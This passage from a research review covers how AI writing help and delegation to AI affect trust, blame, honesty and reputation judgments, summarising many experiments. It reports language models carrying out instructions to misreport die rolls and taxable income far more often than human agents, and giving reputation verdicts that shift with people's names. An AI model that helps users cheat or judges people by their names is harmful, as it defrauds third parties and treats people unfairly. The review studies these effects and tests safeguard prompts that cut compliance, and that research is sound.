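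In the first experiment, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two ratings. A result of 0.5 means the message does not help tell warm people from cold ones. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, a fall similar to the one in the worked example. A message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, although that change could have been due to chance.

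The second experiment added thanks and bragging, and asked participants to rate John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered only the two ratings for kind messages, whereas a simple dislike of AI use should have lowered all four. This fits the view of Khadpe and colleagues that the label makes a message weaker evidence, whether the message is kind or unkind. Support for this view is less firm for unkind messages, because the small rises in their ratings were within the range of chance. Participants' explanations also fit the view. The most common was that John needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 coded reasons suggested that he didn't care, although participants did think him less competent.

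Nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to forgive John or work with him again, so the results concern impressions, not cooperation.

### Messages that ask for trust

When money is at stake, AI help seems to matter less. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports two trust game experiments with 1,637 people. In the game, player A has 10 points and can send any number to player B. The points triple on the way, and B decides how many to return. Before A chose, B wrote a message to encourage trust. For half of the Bs, an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a model much weaker than current ones, suggested text as they typed.

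In the first experiment, whether B had AI help, and whether A knew it, made no reliable difference to the points sent or to how much A reported trusting B. In the second, which had many more message writers, unaided messages earned very slightly more points, but reported trust did not differ. Ratings of B's benevolence and integrity did not change meaningfully either.

The boost in the title refers to trust per minute of writing. Assisted writers finished sooner and received about as many points as unassisted writers, so they earned more points per minute. In the second experiment, this held whether or not A knew about the AI. The measure shows that the sender saves time, but not that A was right to trust the sender. Purcell and colleagues note that they did not assess whether AI led to misplaced trust.

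An earlier study found that AI help could improve how people see each other, as long as they don't suspect it. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text. They randomly gave some people one-click suggested replies like those in email programs. Because participants could not see whether their partner had the suggestions, the researchers could estimate the effect of using them separately from the effect of what the partner believed.

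People whose partners actually used more suggested replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. People who thought their partners were using more suggested replies rated the partners as less cooperative and felt less close to them, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. The replies tended to be cheerful, and a second experiment, which varied their tone, confirmed that sending them changed the mood of a conversation.

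Only the first of these effects came from random assignment. Suspicion may have lowered the ratings, but disliking a partner may also have led people to suspect canned replies. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22), so any penalty for suspicion would often have fallen on people who had written their own messages.

### Hidden, suspected and disclosed use

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from whether the reader knew about the AI. A reader who doesn't know that AI was used treats the words as the sender's own. In the apology example, such a reader would go on believing that 80 percent of careful apologies were sincere when only half were. Hidden use therefore helps the sender, as it did in the conversations Hohenstein and colleagues studied, but makes the reader's judgments less accurate.

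That benefit is at risk if readers later learn that AI was used. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Readers did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it. Telling them at the start made the message less credible and reduced what they learned from it by 17 percent, but did not make the institution less credible. Telling them afterwards substantially damaged their trust in the source. An organisation therefore has a reason to disclose AI use at the start if it expects to be found out, and otherwise a reason to keep quiet.

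In three experiments with Airbnb host profiles, *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch et al., 2019) found that readers distrusted hosts whose profiles they thought AI had written, but only when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing. One possible explanation is that using AI marks out the hosts who made less effort in a mixed group, but reveals nothing about a particular host when every host uses it.

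The effect of disclosing AI use depends largely on what the message was evidence of. A promise to return points in a trust game takes little effort even without AI, and dishonest players can make it as easily as honest ones, so the promise carried little information for AI use to remove. By contrast, the wording of an apology can be most of the evidence that the sender means it. People seem to draw this distinction themselves. According to PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*, many professionals in one survey found AI less suitable for praise or support than for routine updates. Another difference is that the trust game gave all its readers some reason to think about AI. In its first experiment, even those who weren't told whether a partner had the AI assistant knew it was possible.

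### When everyone writes with AI

The studies of individual senders mostly measure the advantage of using AI while others do not, or before readers have adjusted. Once everyone uses AI, senders can still save time, but they lose their advantage over one another. On Freelancer.com, the average number of applications per coding job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and each application's chance of success fell by more than half. AI may not account for all of that increase, but workers have a reason to send more applications when each one takes less effort to write.

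Senders may also have to do more to stand out. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which AI helps weaker job applicants more than stronger ones. Stronger applicants must then produce something more impressive to distinguish themselves, and the extra effort can exceed what AI saves. If distinguishing themselves would take too much effort, both kinds of applicant send the same thing and employers cannot tell them apart.

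Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, reach a similar result for people who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If the output is valuable only as evidence of ability, as with a student's exercise, nobody gains from AI in the equilibrium where output still reveals who is able. The most able people may work harder than before, because others can now buy work of the standard that used to distinguish them. If the output is valuable in itself and AI is cheap enough, everyone gains.

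That condition suggests that the lasting gain from AI depends on the kind of message. Clear instructions or a well-organised report are useful whoever wrote them, so the gain lasts. A thank-you note mainly serves to show gratitude, so if everyone can produce an eloquent one without effort, senders gain only the time they save.

The economist Bo Cowgill, discussing his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that under some conditions AI makes differences in skill clearer. This could happen if abler people also used AI better. On Freelancer.com, the tool narrowed differences in how closely workers tailored their letters, but Cui and colleagues found that better writers spent longer editing its drafts, and that the same worker was more likely to get an offer after editing for longer. An AI-assisted letter may therefore still reflect a worker's attention, although workers may also have edited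 more for jobs that suited them.

### Was good writing a fair test?

Some people would welcome the loss of this signal. Fluent prose favours native speakers, the well educated and anyone with a friend who can edit, and a shy person may be sorrier than someone who apologises eloquently. If AI removes an obstacle unrelated to ability or sincerity, readers could judge people better. A study by Emma Wiles and colleagues, cited by Vaccari, offers some evidence for this in hiring. Writing assistance that did not use generative AI led to more hiring, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied. Correcting mistakes in a CV seems to have helped workers without hiding anything employers needed to know.

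The objection works less well for tailored applications. Employers on Freelancer.com paid for evidence that the worker had read the job post, which predicted good work, rather than for clean English as such. An AI could preserve that evidence if it only fixed the grammar of a worker's own reply, but not if it wrote the whole reply. The old test was still not entirely fair, since people who know English less well take longer to read and answer a post in it.

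Employers can use other signals in place of writing, but each excludes some applicants. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew by 22 percent after the tool arrived. Reputation comes from past jobs, so employers who rely on it favour established workers over newcomers. If Galdin and Silbert's estimates are right, it is also a poor guide to the differences that proposals used to reveal. Human writing may become more valuable where readers can identify it. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

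Employers can also watch people work. In Vaccari's model, abler people have a larger advantage in supervised trials than in writing. Professional bodies are already moving towards supervised testing. From March 2026 the accountancy body ACCA held its session exams at test centres wherever it had them, citing concerns about the security of remote exams. But supervision takes time and money, and an employer with 60 applicants for a $100 job cannot give each of them a trial.

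AI could also make checking easier. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who decide which papers to examine closely. As writing takes less effort, they check fewer authors, ignoring those with poor reputations and accepting those with good ones unchecked. If AI reduces the effort of checking twice as fast as the effort of writing, the trend reverses until readers check every paper. Easier checking helps when readers can test the content, such as a calculation or code, but they can't test an apology this way because what matters is whether the sender means it.

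People can still judge each other by their conduct. Someone who repairs the damage they did, or stops doing what caused it, gives evidence that an AI-written message cannot. Friends and colleagues can wait for that evidence, but a stranger who must decide right away whether to deal with someone has to rely on other people's reports, which an AI may also have written.

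## Decisions delegated to AI: trust, honesty and blame

An AI can make choices for people as well as write for them. A language model can decide how much money to offer someone, whether to cooperate with them, or how much income to declare, while its user keeps the gains. Delegating these choices could weaken cooperation in three ways. People may ask an AI to do things they would not do themselves, others may trust them less or treat them less fairly, and onlookers may blame them less when someone loses out. Delegating to another person could have the same effects, so research on human delegates provides a baseline for what AI adds.

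### Blame and human go-betweens

Onlookers tend to blame people less for a selfish act when someone else carries it out, even if that person has no real say in it. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, Coffman (2011) tested this with groups of four. Player A could split $10 with player C, keeping at least half, or sell player B the right to make the split. A chose the price, from $5 to $10, and B could not refuse. B then had to keep at least that much of the $10. Selling for $10 therefore left C with nothing, just as if A had kept the whole sum. Player D could then reduce A's earnings by any amount, at no cost to D.

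Sixty-four people took part, each playing every role once. As player D, they took an average of $5.22 from an A who kept all $10, but only $4.30 from an A who sold to B for $10. When A sold for $5 and B kept everything, they took an average of $1.27 from A, even though C again got nothing.

In a variant where A could let the middle player take money from C, however, doing so did not reliably reduce the penalty. Intermediaries may also reduce the credit people get for good deeds. In a separate study, Coffman found that an intermediary reduced the rewards people gave for charitable donations.

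The go-between has more power in *Shifting the Blame*, by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012). Player A, player B and two receivers shared 20 points. The fair split gave everyone 5, and the unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the receivers 1 each. A could choose a split or hand the choice to B, the go-between. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take up to 7 points from the other players. In another version, A could hand the choice to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40 percent of the time.

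| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B was the most profitable option for A, earning 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Many players seem to have expected this, since 17 percent delegated when receivers could not punish and 56 percent did when they could. When people played the game ten times, receivers continued to spare A, and delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

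Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern by how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair split. In the main version, 39 percent of all groups ended with that split, as did 40 percent of those in which A delegated. Delegating therefore barely changed the chance of an unfair split, while B's choosing it raised the chance from 40 to 100 percent. By this measure, B bore nearly all the responsibility. The measure predicted penalties better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions.

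This measure of responsibility does not fully explain how people punish. By this measure a die cannot be responsible, so if A delegates to one, A should bear all the blame for an unfair result. Yet receivers took about a third less from A in that case than when A chose the unfair result directly. Grossman and Oexl found that observers punished selfish people less when those people delegated the decision, even to someone who had no power to choose fairly, and punished the powerless delegate more.

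An AI delegate could resemble either the person or the die. With a human delegate, the total penalty hardly changed (5.02 points when A chose the unfair split, 5.27 when B did), so somebody still had a reason to be fair. With the die, the total fell from 4.99 to 3.66 points, because most of the blame that A avoided didn't shift to anyone else. An AI has no earnings to lose, so blame shifted to it may deter no one unless its developer is held responsible for what it does.

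### Blame after AI advice

Advice is a weaker form of delegation because the person still makes the choice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), evaluators could pay to punish real people who had acted selfishly or generously. Some of those people had first read advice from an AI or a human to act selfishly or to act generously, and others had received no advice.

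Evaluators punished selfish people less if they had followed selfish advice, and more if they had ignored generous advice, than if they had received no advice. The researchers had expected human advice to have a greater effect than AI advice, because people attribute more intention to humans and might therefore hold a human adviser more responsible. Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI rather than a human, but punished both groups about equally. The leniency therefore depends on what the adviser recommended and is not specific to AI.

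In an experiment by Leib, Köbis and Rilke (2024), advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human, and telling them the source made no difference. Advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. An AI assistant that gives selfish advice could therefore increase bad conduct and also reduce the penalty for it. A human adviser could do the same, but one assistant can advise far more people.

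None of these experiments let observers punish someone whose AI had made the selfish choice itself. The results with the die suggest that such a person would escape some of the blame, but they may not apply to a language model, which seems more like a person than a die does and may have been following its owner's instructions.

### How others treat someone who uses an AI

In most real dealings, the other party also has to decide how to behave towards someone who has delegated. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied this in five games with about 2,900 people. Two people played each game and received the resulting money, but ChatGPT could make the decision for one of them.

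In one condition, the AI took over at random half of the time. In another, people chose whether to delegate to it. In both conditions, the other player made one decision in case the partner decided and another in case the AI did. In a third condition, people could delegate secretly, so the other player made a single decision without knowing whether the partner or the AI was deciding.

The games test different things:

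- In this version of the trust game, the first player can send only 2 points, which triple to 6, or nothing.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 each and two refusers get 3 each. If only one cooperates, the refuser gets 8 and the cooperator 1.
- In the stag hunt, two cooperators get 8 each and two refusers get 4 each. If only one cooperates, the refuser gets 5 and the cooperator 1. Nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, so the main reason to refuse is doubt about the partner.
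- In the coordination game, players earn more if they pick the same one of five planets.
- In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 10 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects it.

The table combines the two conditions in which players knew who was deciding.

| Player's decision | When the partner decided | When the AI decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent points in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
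| Points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Points offered in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All these differences were larger than chance would explain, although the last was tiny. Some probably reflect distrust, especially in the stag hunt. Distrust can't explain why people returned less in the trust game, because they were deciding what to do if the AI had already sent them the points. They seem to have felt less obliged to repay a favour from an AI, even though a person had given up the points. In a questionnaire, they also said they cared less about equal outcomes when an AI decided for the other person.

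The distrust of ChatGPT was partly mistaken. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so players who refused to cooperate in the stag hunt gave up 3 points. Caution made more sense in the trust game, where ChatGPT returned little. Players got no feedback between games, so they could not learn how ChatGPT behaved. Dvorak and colleagues note that people might correct such mistakes over repeated interactions.

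People reacted about as badly when the AI had taken over at random as when their partner had chosen to use it, so they were not mainly penalising the decision to delegate. They reacted no better when the AI followed the partner's answers to seven questions about personality and values. People who had used ChatGPT before also reacted no better than those who had not.

The experiment had no human delegates, so it cannot show how much of the reaction is specific to AI. Other evidence suggests that some of it is. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which varied separately whether the partner was a bot and whether players believed it was. People cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this advantage disappeared when they knew they were playing with a bot. This is an example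 of the machine penalty, the tendency to cooperate less with a partner believed to be a machine than with a human who behaves the same way. Someone who delegates to an AI seems to face at least part of this penalty.

### Secret delegation

People who delegate in secret avoid the penalty. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players who could not tell whether they faced a person or an AI treated their partners as they would a person, even though they expected others to delegate often. Players delegated 41 percent of their decisions when they could hide it and 38 percent when they could not. The rates ranged from about a quarter of decisions in the stag hunt to more than half of those about whether to send points in the trust game. These rates may overstate how much people wanted to delegate, because players who decided for themselves also had to write a justification.

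Such delegation is hard to detect from the decisions alone. Another 647 people tried to pick out the AI's choice from pairs of human and AI decisions, and did better than guessing only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56 percent of the time. Written justifications revealed the AI more often, since the AI's tended to be more technical than people's.

Hidden delegation did little harm within the experiment. The AI's choices raised average earnings in most of the games, and when it cooperated, most of the gain went to the other player. Hidden delegation becomes a problem when people use someone's past choices to decide whether to trust them.

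Suppose trustworthy people cooperate 80 percent of the time, untrustworthy people cooperate 20 percent of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Someone who cooperates then has an 80 percent chance of being trustworthy. Now suppose both kinds secretly leave 40 percent of their decisions to an AI that always cooperates. Their rates of cooperation rise to 88 and 52 percent, and the chance that a cooperator is trustworthy falls to 63 percent. A refusal is as informative as before, because it must have come from a person, but refusals fall from 50 to 30 percent of decisions. Cooperation increases, but observers learn less about whom they could trust to cooperate without an AI.

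### Asking a machine to cheat

That example assumes the AI behaves well, but its owner may not want it to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, examined what people ask an AI to do when cheating earns them more money. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

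The researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what to report after each number. Others chose whether to train the program on example reports that were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
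|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the figures for them were nearly the same as in the first experiment. The figure for the dial may exaggerate dishonesty, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers.

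Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to say how. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and still feel honest, which is harder after writing an explicit order to lie, such as "report six after a two". This does not fully explain the results, because people who wrote explicit rules were also less honest than those who reported for themselves, a difference the researchers had not expected.

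The type of instruction seems to matter more than whether the delegate is a machine. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and there was no clear sign that they asked the model for more. In a fourth study, people earned money from a sorting task and owed a tax on it that went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and machines 82.9 percent, a small but reliable difference.

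People also use human delegates to avoid responsibility. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reviews an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose an agent to share money for them tended to pick whichever agent gave the least. Participants in an additional study by Köbis and colleagues similarly preferred agents with a record of dishonest reports, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. For the person delegating, AI mainly adds new ways of making a request, such as setting a dial, which few people would use with a human assistant.

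### Agents that refuse and agents that comply

A dishonest request does damage only if the agent carries it out, and humans and machines differed much more in whether they did so. Köbis and colleagues gave the die-roll instructions to 975 people and to language models. The human agents earned more if their reports matched what the writer of the instructions had wanted, so they earned less if they refused to cheat.

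Both humans and models nearly always complied with honest instructions. When asked to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of such requests across the die-roll and tax tasks. The models complied less often in the tax task, but still did so about 60 percent of the time. The gap between humans and models remained when the researchers gave humans the instructions meant for machines and vice versa, so the wording of the requests did not explain it.

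This is the clearest difference in these experiments between delegating to AI and delegating to a person. A human agent who refuses can stop an offence before any bystander has to notice or punish it. Cheap machine agents could remove that check even if people ask for dishonesty no more often than before, and requests may also increase because delegating takes so little effort.

Developers can restore some of the check. The researchers tested three safeguard messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting die rolls was dishonest, and a direct ban ("you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"). They put each message either in the model's background instructions, which users do not see, or at the end of the user's request.

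The ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually refused to cheat with any of the six combinations, but the other three models still usually complied with requests to cheat unless the ban came at the end. This is inconvenient for developers, who would have to foresee each form of cheating and add a ban on it to the user's request. Reminders worked better in the tax task, where even general ones at the end of the request made every model except Llama mostly honest. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones.

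### When delegation makes people more cooperative

Some experiments have found that people cooperate more when they delegate decisions, for example by programming a car's air conditioning in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a game in which six players started with 40 units each and gave 0, 2 or 4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. They kept whatever they had left if the fund reached 120, and otherwise had a 90 percent chance of losing it.

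When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each person picked one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups reached it, and when people set up their own programs, 7 of 8 did. These samples are small, and three more failures among the 15 groups would have lowered their success rate to that of the groups who played for themselves.

A program may help by committing its owner to a plan. Someone playing in person may start generously and then hold back after seeing others give little, but someone who has picked a program can't change course. People can also get this benefit without a machine. In earlier work reviewed by the same paper, people who stated in advance what they would do in every situation behaved as fairly as people who programmed an agent. In other experiments, human delegates have also helped groups reach shared targets.

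The benefit also depends on the task. When people design programs to negotiate for them, the programs tend to bargain more selfishly than people do in person. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI raises or lowers cooperation and honesty. The effect may depend partly on what the owner has to decide. In the collective risk game, people chose how much their program would contribute, and they were likely to lose everything if the group fell short. In the die-roll task, people who used the dial could profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it, and no other player lost money.

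People did not necessarily trust programs that cooperated. Of the 16 groups made up of three people and three programs, 11 reached the target, about the same rate as groups of people alone. In the five groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people believed the humans had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

Many people would rather not delegate such decisions. Most participants in the collective risk game said they would prefer to play for themselves next time. In the die-roll and tax tasks, 74 percent of those who had written instructions also said they would prefer to do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had asked for cheating. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest that systems should always let people make the decision themselves, and perhaps make that the default.

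## Language models as judges of reputation

People can ask a language model who was in the wrong in a quarrel with a friend, and employers or landlords can ask one what an applicant is like. In both cases the model fills the observer's role in indirect reciprocity. Whether cooperation survives then depends on the model's assessment rule and on whether everyone who asks gets the same verdict.

### Extracting a model's assessment rule

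In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) measured the rules that 21 models from nine companies use to judge reputation. They wrote short descriptions in which a donor either helped a recipient or did not. Each description stated whether the model had previously considered the recipient good or bad. The model then had to call the donor "good" or "bad".

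The researchers combined five wordings, two actions, two prior reputations, 240 pairs of names and nine contexts into 43,200 descriptions. Some contexts included only the recipient's wish for help, while others specified that the recipient needed money to eat and would gain more than the donor lost. A model's rule consists of four percentages, which show how often it called the donor good for each combination of the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. A perfect image scorer, for example, would approve of all help and no refusals.

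| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
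| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Approves of nearly everything |

The models largely agreed about how to treat people with a good reputation but disagreed about people with a bad one. All 21 usually approved of helping people with a good reputation, and all but Llama 2 7B usually disapproved of refusing. For people with a bad reputation, fifteen models had approval rates above 95 percent for helping, but approval rates for refusing ranged from 1 to 84 percent. In most model families, newer and larger versions approved of such refusals more often.

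These differences affect whether a donor gains by refusing to help a cheat. The following estimates assume the usual stakes, in which helping takes 1 from the donor and gives the recipient 3. They also assume that everyone helps only people in good standing and that a reputation lasts until its owner next needs help. If people rely on Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge reputations, a donor who refuses a cheat saves 1, but the chance of a good reputation falls from 96 to 14 percent, so the donor loses help worth about 2.5. With GPT-4o, the lost help is worth about 0.9, so the donor roughly breaks even. With Llama 3.3 70B, refusing raises the chance of a good reputation from 27 to 83 percent, so the donor saves 1 and also gains help worth about 1.7.

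Two features of the method limit what the percentages mean. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, especially when the donor had not helped, and Pires and colleagues left those replies out of the averages. Declining may be the best answer when the evidence is only two sentences long, but a scale of good and bad has no place for it. They also did not ask people to judge the descriptions, so the results compare the models with one another but not with human observers.

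### Public and private reputation

Theorists distinguish between public and private reputations. Reputations are public when everyone shares the same opinion of each person, usually because gossip spreads quickly. They are private when each observer has a separate opinion and doesn't share it with others (Pires, 2025, *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*).

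When reputations are private, a justified refusal looks like cheating to anyone who believes the recipient is honest. Theorists call this the punishment dilemma.

Pires and colleagues simulated both cases with populations of 100. Each simulated person always helped, always refused, or helped only people in good standing, and tended to copy those who earned more. Everyone judged by the same rule. When reputations were public and recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, people helped in about 96 percent of encounters under stern judging, 75 percent under simple standing, 51 percent under image scoring and 24 percent under shunning. Most of the language models' rules lay between image scoring and simple standing. GPT-4o's rule was close to simple standing but led to less help than that would suggest, because it sometimes excused people who refused to help someone in good standing.

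The ranking of the rules changed when reputations were private. Llama 3.3 70B's rule, the best of the 21 when reputations were public, now sustained almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule sustained moderate cooperation in both cases. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor.

A developer therefore cannot pick the best rule for a model without knowing how the model's verdicts will circulate. The simulation also shows that people can disagree even when they consult the same model. In the private version, everyone sees every act and applies the same rule, but people occasionally misremember a verdict and then judge the next donor by what they remember. Real users would differ much more, since each tells the model a different side of the story.

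### One judge for three people

Suppose Ann and Ben both consult a model that follows stern judging. Carl has cheated someone. Ann remembers this, but Ben wrongly remembers Carl as honest. Ann then refuses to help Carl. She describes him to the model as a cheat and gets the answer that she acted well. Ben describes Carl as honest and gets the answer that Ann acted badly. Because of Ben's mistake, they now disagree about Ann as well as Carl, even though they asked the same model.

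The quarrel cannot start if the model keeps the record itself and gives everyone the same answer about Carl. Ben then learns that Carl cheated and that Ann was right to refuse him. A shared judge can solve the punishment dilemma this way, but only with a shared record as well as a shared rule.

Now suppose Carl was honest and the judge recorded his conduct wrongly. Ann and Ben both refuse to help him and keep a good reputation for doing so. If Ben knows Carl well and helps him anyway, the judge gives Ben a bad reputation too. Without the judge, Ann and Ben might have disagreed about Carl, which would have given them a reason to look into what he did.

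If Ann and Ben each misjudge one person in ten, independently of each other, they disagree about 18 percent of people and are both wrong about 1 percent. If they both rely on a shared judge with the same error rate, they never disagree, but they are both wrong about 10 percent of people. Honest people lose the same amount of help on average, but instead of each being wrongly refused about one time in ten, one in ten is refused by everyone and the rest are never wrongly refused.

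A model that judges reputations would also have to be more accurate than a group of people who compare their judgments. If three people each err independently one time in ten and go with the majority, they are wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Real opinions are seldom independent, so the true figure would be higher, but a model that is only as accurate as one careful person could still do worse than the group.

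### An artificial agent that refuses cheats

An AI could also ease the punishment dilemma by taking part in the exchanges itself. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which each person sometimes deals with an artificial agent. The agent helps people it has recorded as good and refuses the rest, and any copies of it share one set of opinions. In the main version of the model, people judge the agent only by whether it helps. This assumption is based on earlier research suggesting that people judge machines by their actions and humans more by their intentions.

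Without the agent, private reputations led to almost no cooperation under any rule except image scoring. Under simple standing, cooperation became common when only a small share of dealings were with the agent. Under stern judging and shunning, cooperation changed little until that share passed a threshold, and then nearly everyone cooperated.

The agent works partly because it deals with so many people directly and can tell who helps and who doesn't. It rewards those who help and refuses those who don't, so refusing to help is no longer the most profitable choice. People also see how others treat the agent, which gives them better evidence about who cooperates. This second effect disappeared under stern judging when people judged the agent by the same rule they used for each other, and they disagreed as much as before.

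Agreement did not always increase with cooperation. As cooperation rose, disagreement fell under simple standing but increased under shunning, because people had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad. A judge that made everyone agree could therefore leave a community worse off if the shared view was too harsh.

The agent had to discriminate to be useful. An agent that helped everyone reduced cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that refused everyone usually reduced it too. Pires and Santos (2024) found a similar pattern with public reputations in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*. Under three of the four rules, adding four discriminating agents to a population of 100 was enough to turn widespread refusal into much more cooperation, even when the recipient gained only twice what the helper gave up. Agents that always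 helped made little difference to how others behaved, and a small number that always refused eliminated any existing cooperation.

If the simulated people deal with the discriminating agent often enough, they stop checking reputations and help everyone, leaving only the agent to refuse help. This saves them effort, but a population of unconditional helpers is easy to exploit if the agent fails or its owner withdraws it. The simulated people follow fixed rules for judging and copying, and no one has checked either model against human behaviour.

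### Forgiveness in groups

Many interactions involve more than two people, and someone who contributes to a group helps its honest and dishonest members alike. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which assessment rules sustain cooperation in such groups. In its model, three people each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pot, which grows by a factor of R and is then split equally among all three.

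With R at 2, three contributors gain 1 each. If one person withholds, the other two people's contributions grow to 4, so the free rider gains 1.33 and the two contributors gain 0.33 each. Free riding therefore earns more than contributing unless the others respond. If the others withhold whenever someone with a bad reputation is in the group, the free rider gets nothing once the bad reputation is known.

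Wei and colleagues searched all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a way of acting. They found 656 that kept cooperation stable when R was 2, but only 128 still did so at 1.1, where contributing brings much less. All 128 follow a principle the researchers call "all good, help; one bad, halt". People must contribute when both other group members are in good standing, but a person in good standing may withhold when exactly one of the others is in bad standing. The response to a single cheat matters most because cheats are rare in a cooperative population, so two seldom meet in one group.

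Between September and December 2025, the researchers then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether contributing or withholding was acceptable in each situation. They called the actions X and Y to avoid loaded words, and asked each question 50 times. Given only the basic facts, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the others' reputations, which is close to image scoring. When the instructions explained that withholding could be a justified sanction, the models approved of it more often against two people with bad reputations. When only one person had a bad reputation, they approved of it in a minority of cases.

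Wei and colleagues conclude that the language models are too forgiving to prevent exploitation in the long run. That is true by the standard of the paper's own model, but the language models' answers are not unreasonable. Withholding help from a group with one cheat also harms its honest member, and many people would object to that. The language models were also asked whether an action was acceptable, and someone can find it acceptable to help a cheat without thinking that doing so deserves a good reputation.

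The results for GPT-5 also complicate the trend towards excusing justified refusals that Pires and colleagues saw. GPT-5 is newer than any model they tested, the latest of which dates from February 2025, but its answers were closer to image scoring than GPT-4o's. The two studies used different games and wording, so the trend may not have reversed. The difference does suggest that a model does not apply a single rule to every kind of dispute. All the models in both studies are at least a year old, and neither study can show how newer models judge.

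### Names, circumstances and instructions

The donor's and recipient's names also changed the verdicts, although they should not matter. The descriptions never stated anyone's sex or origin, so the models could infer these only from the names. On average, the 21 models were more lenient towards a woman who refused to help a man than towards a man who refused to help a woman. Verdicts also varied with the region of the world a name was associated with, most of all when the donor's and recipient's names came from different regions. These differences reached almost 10 percent.

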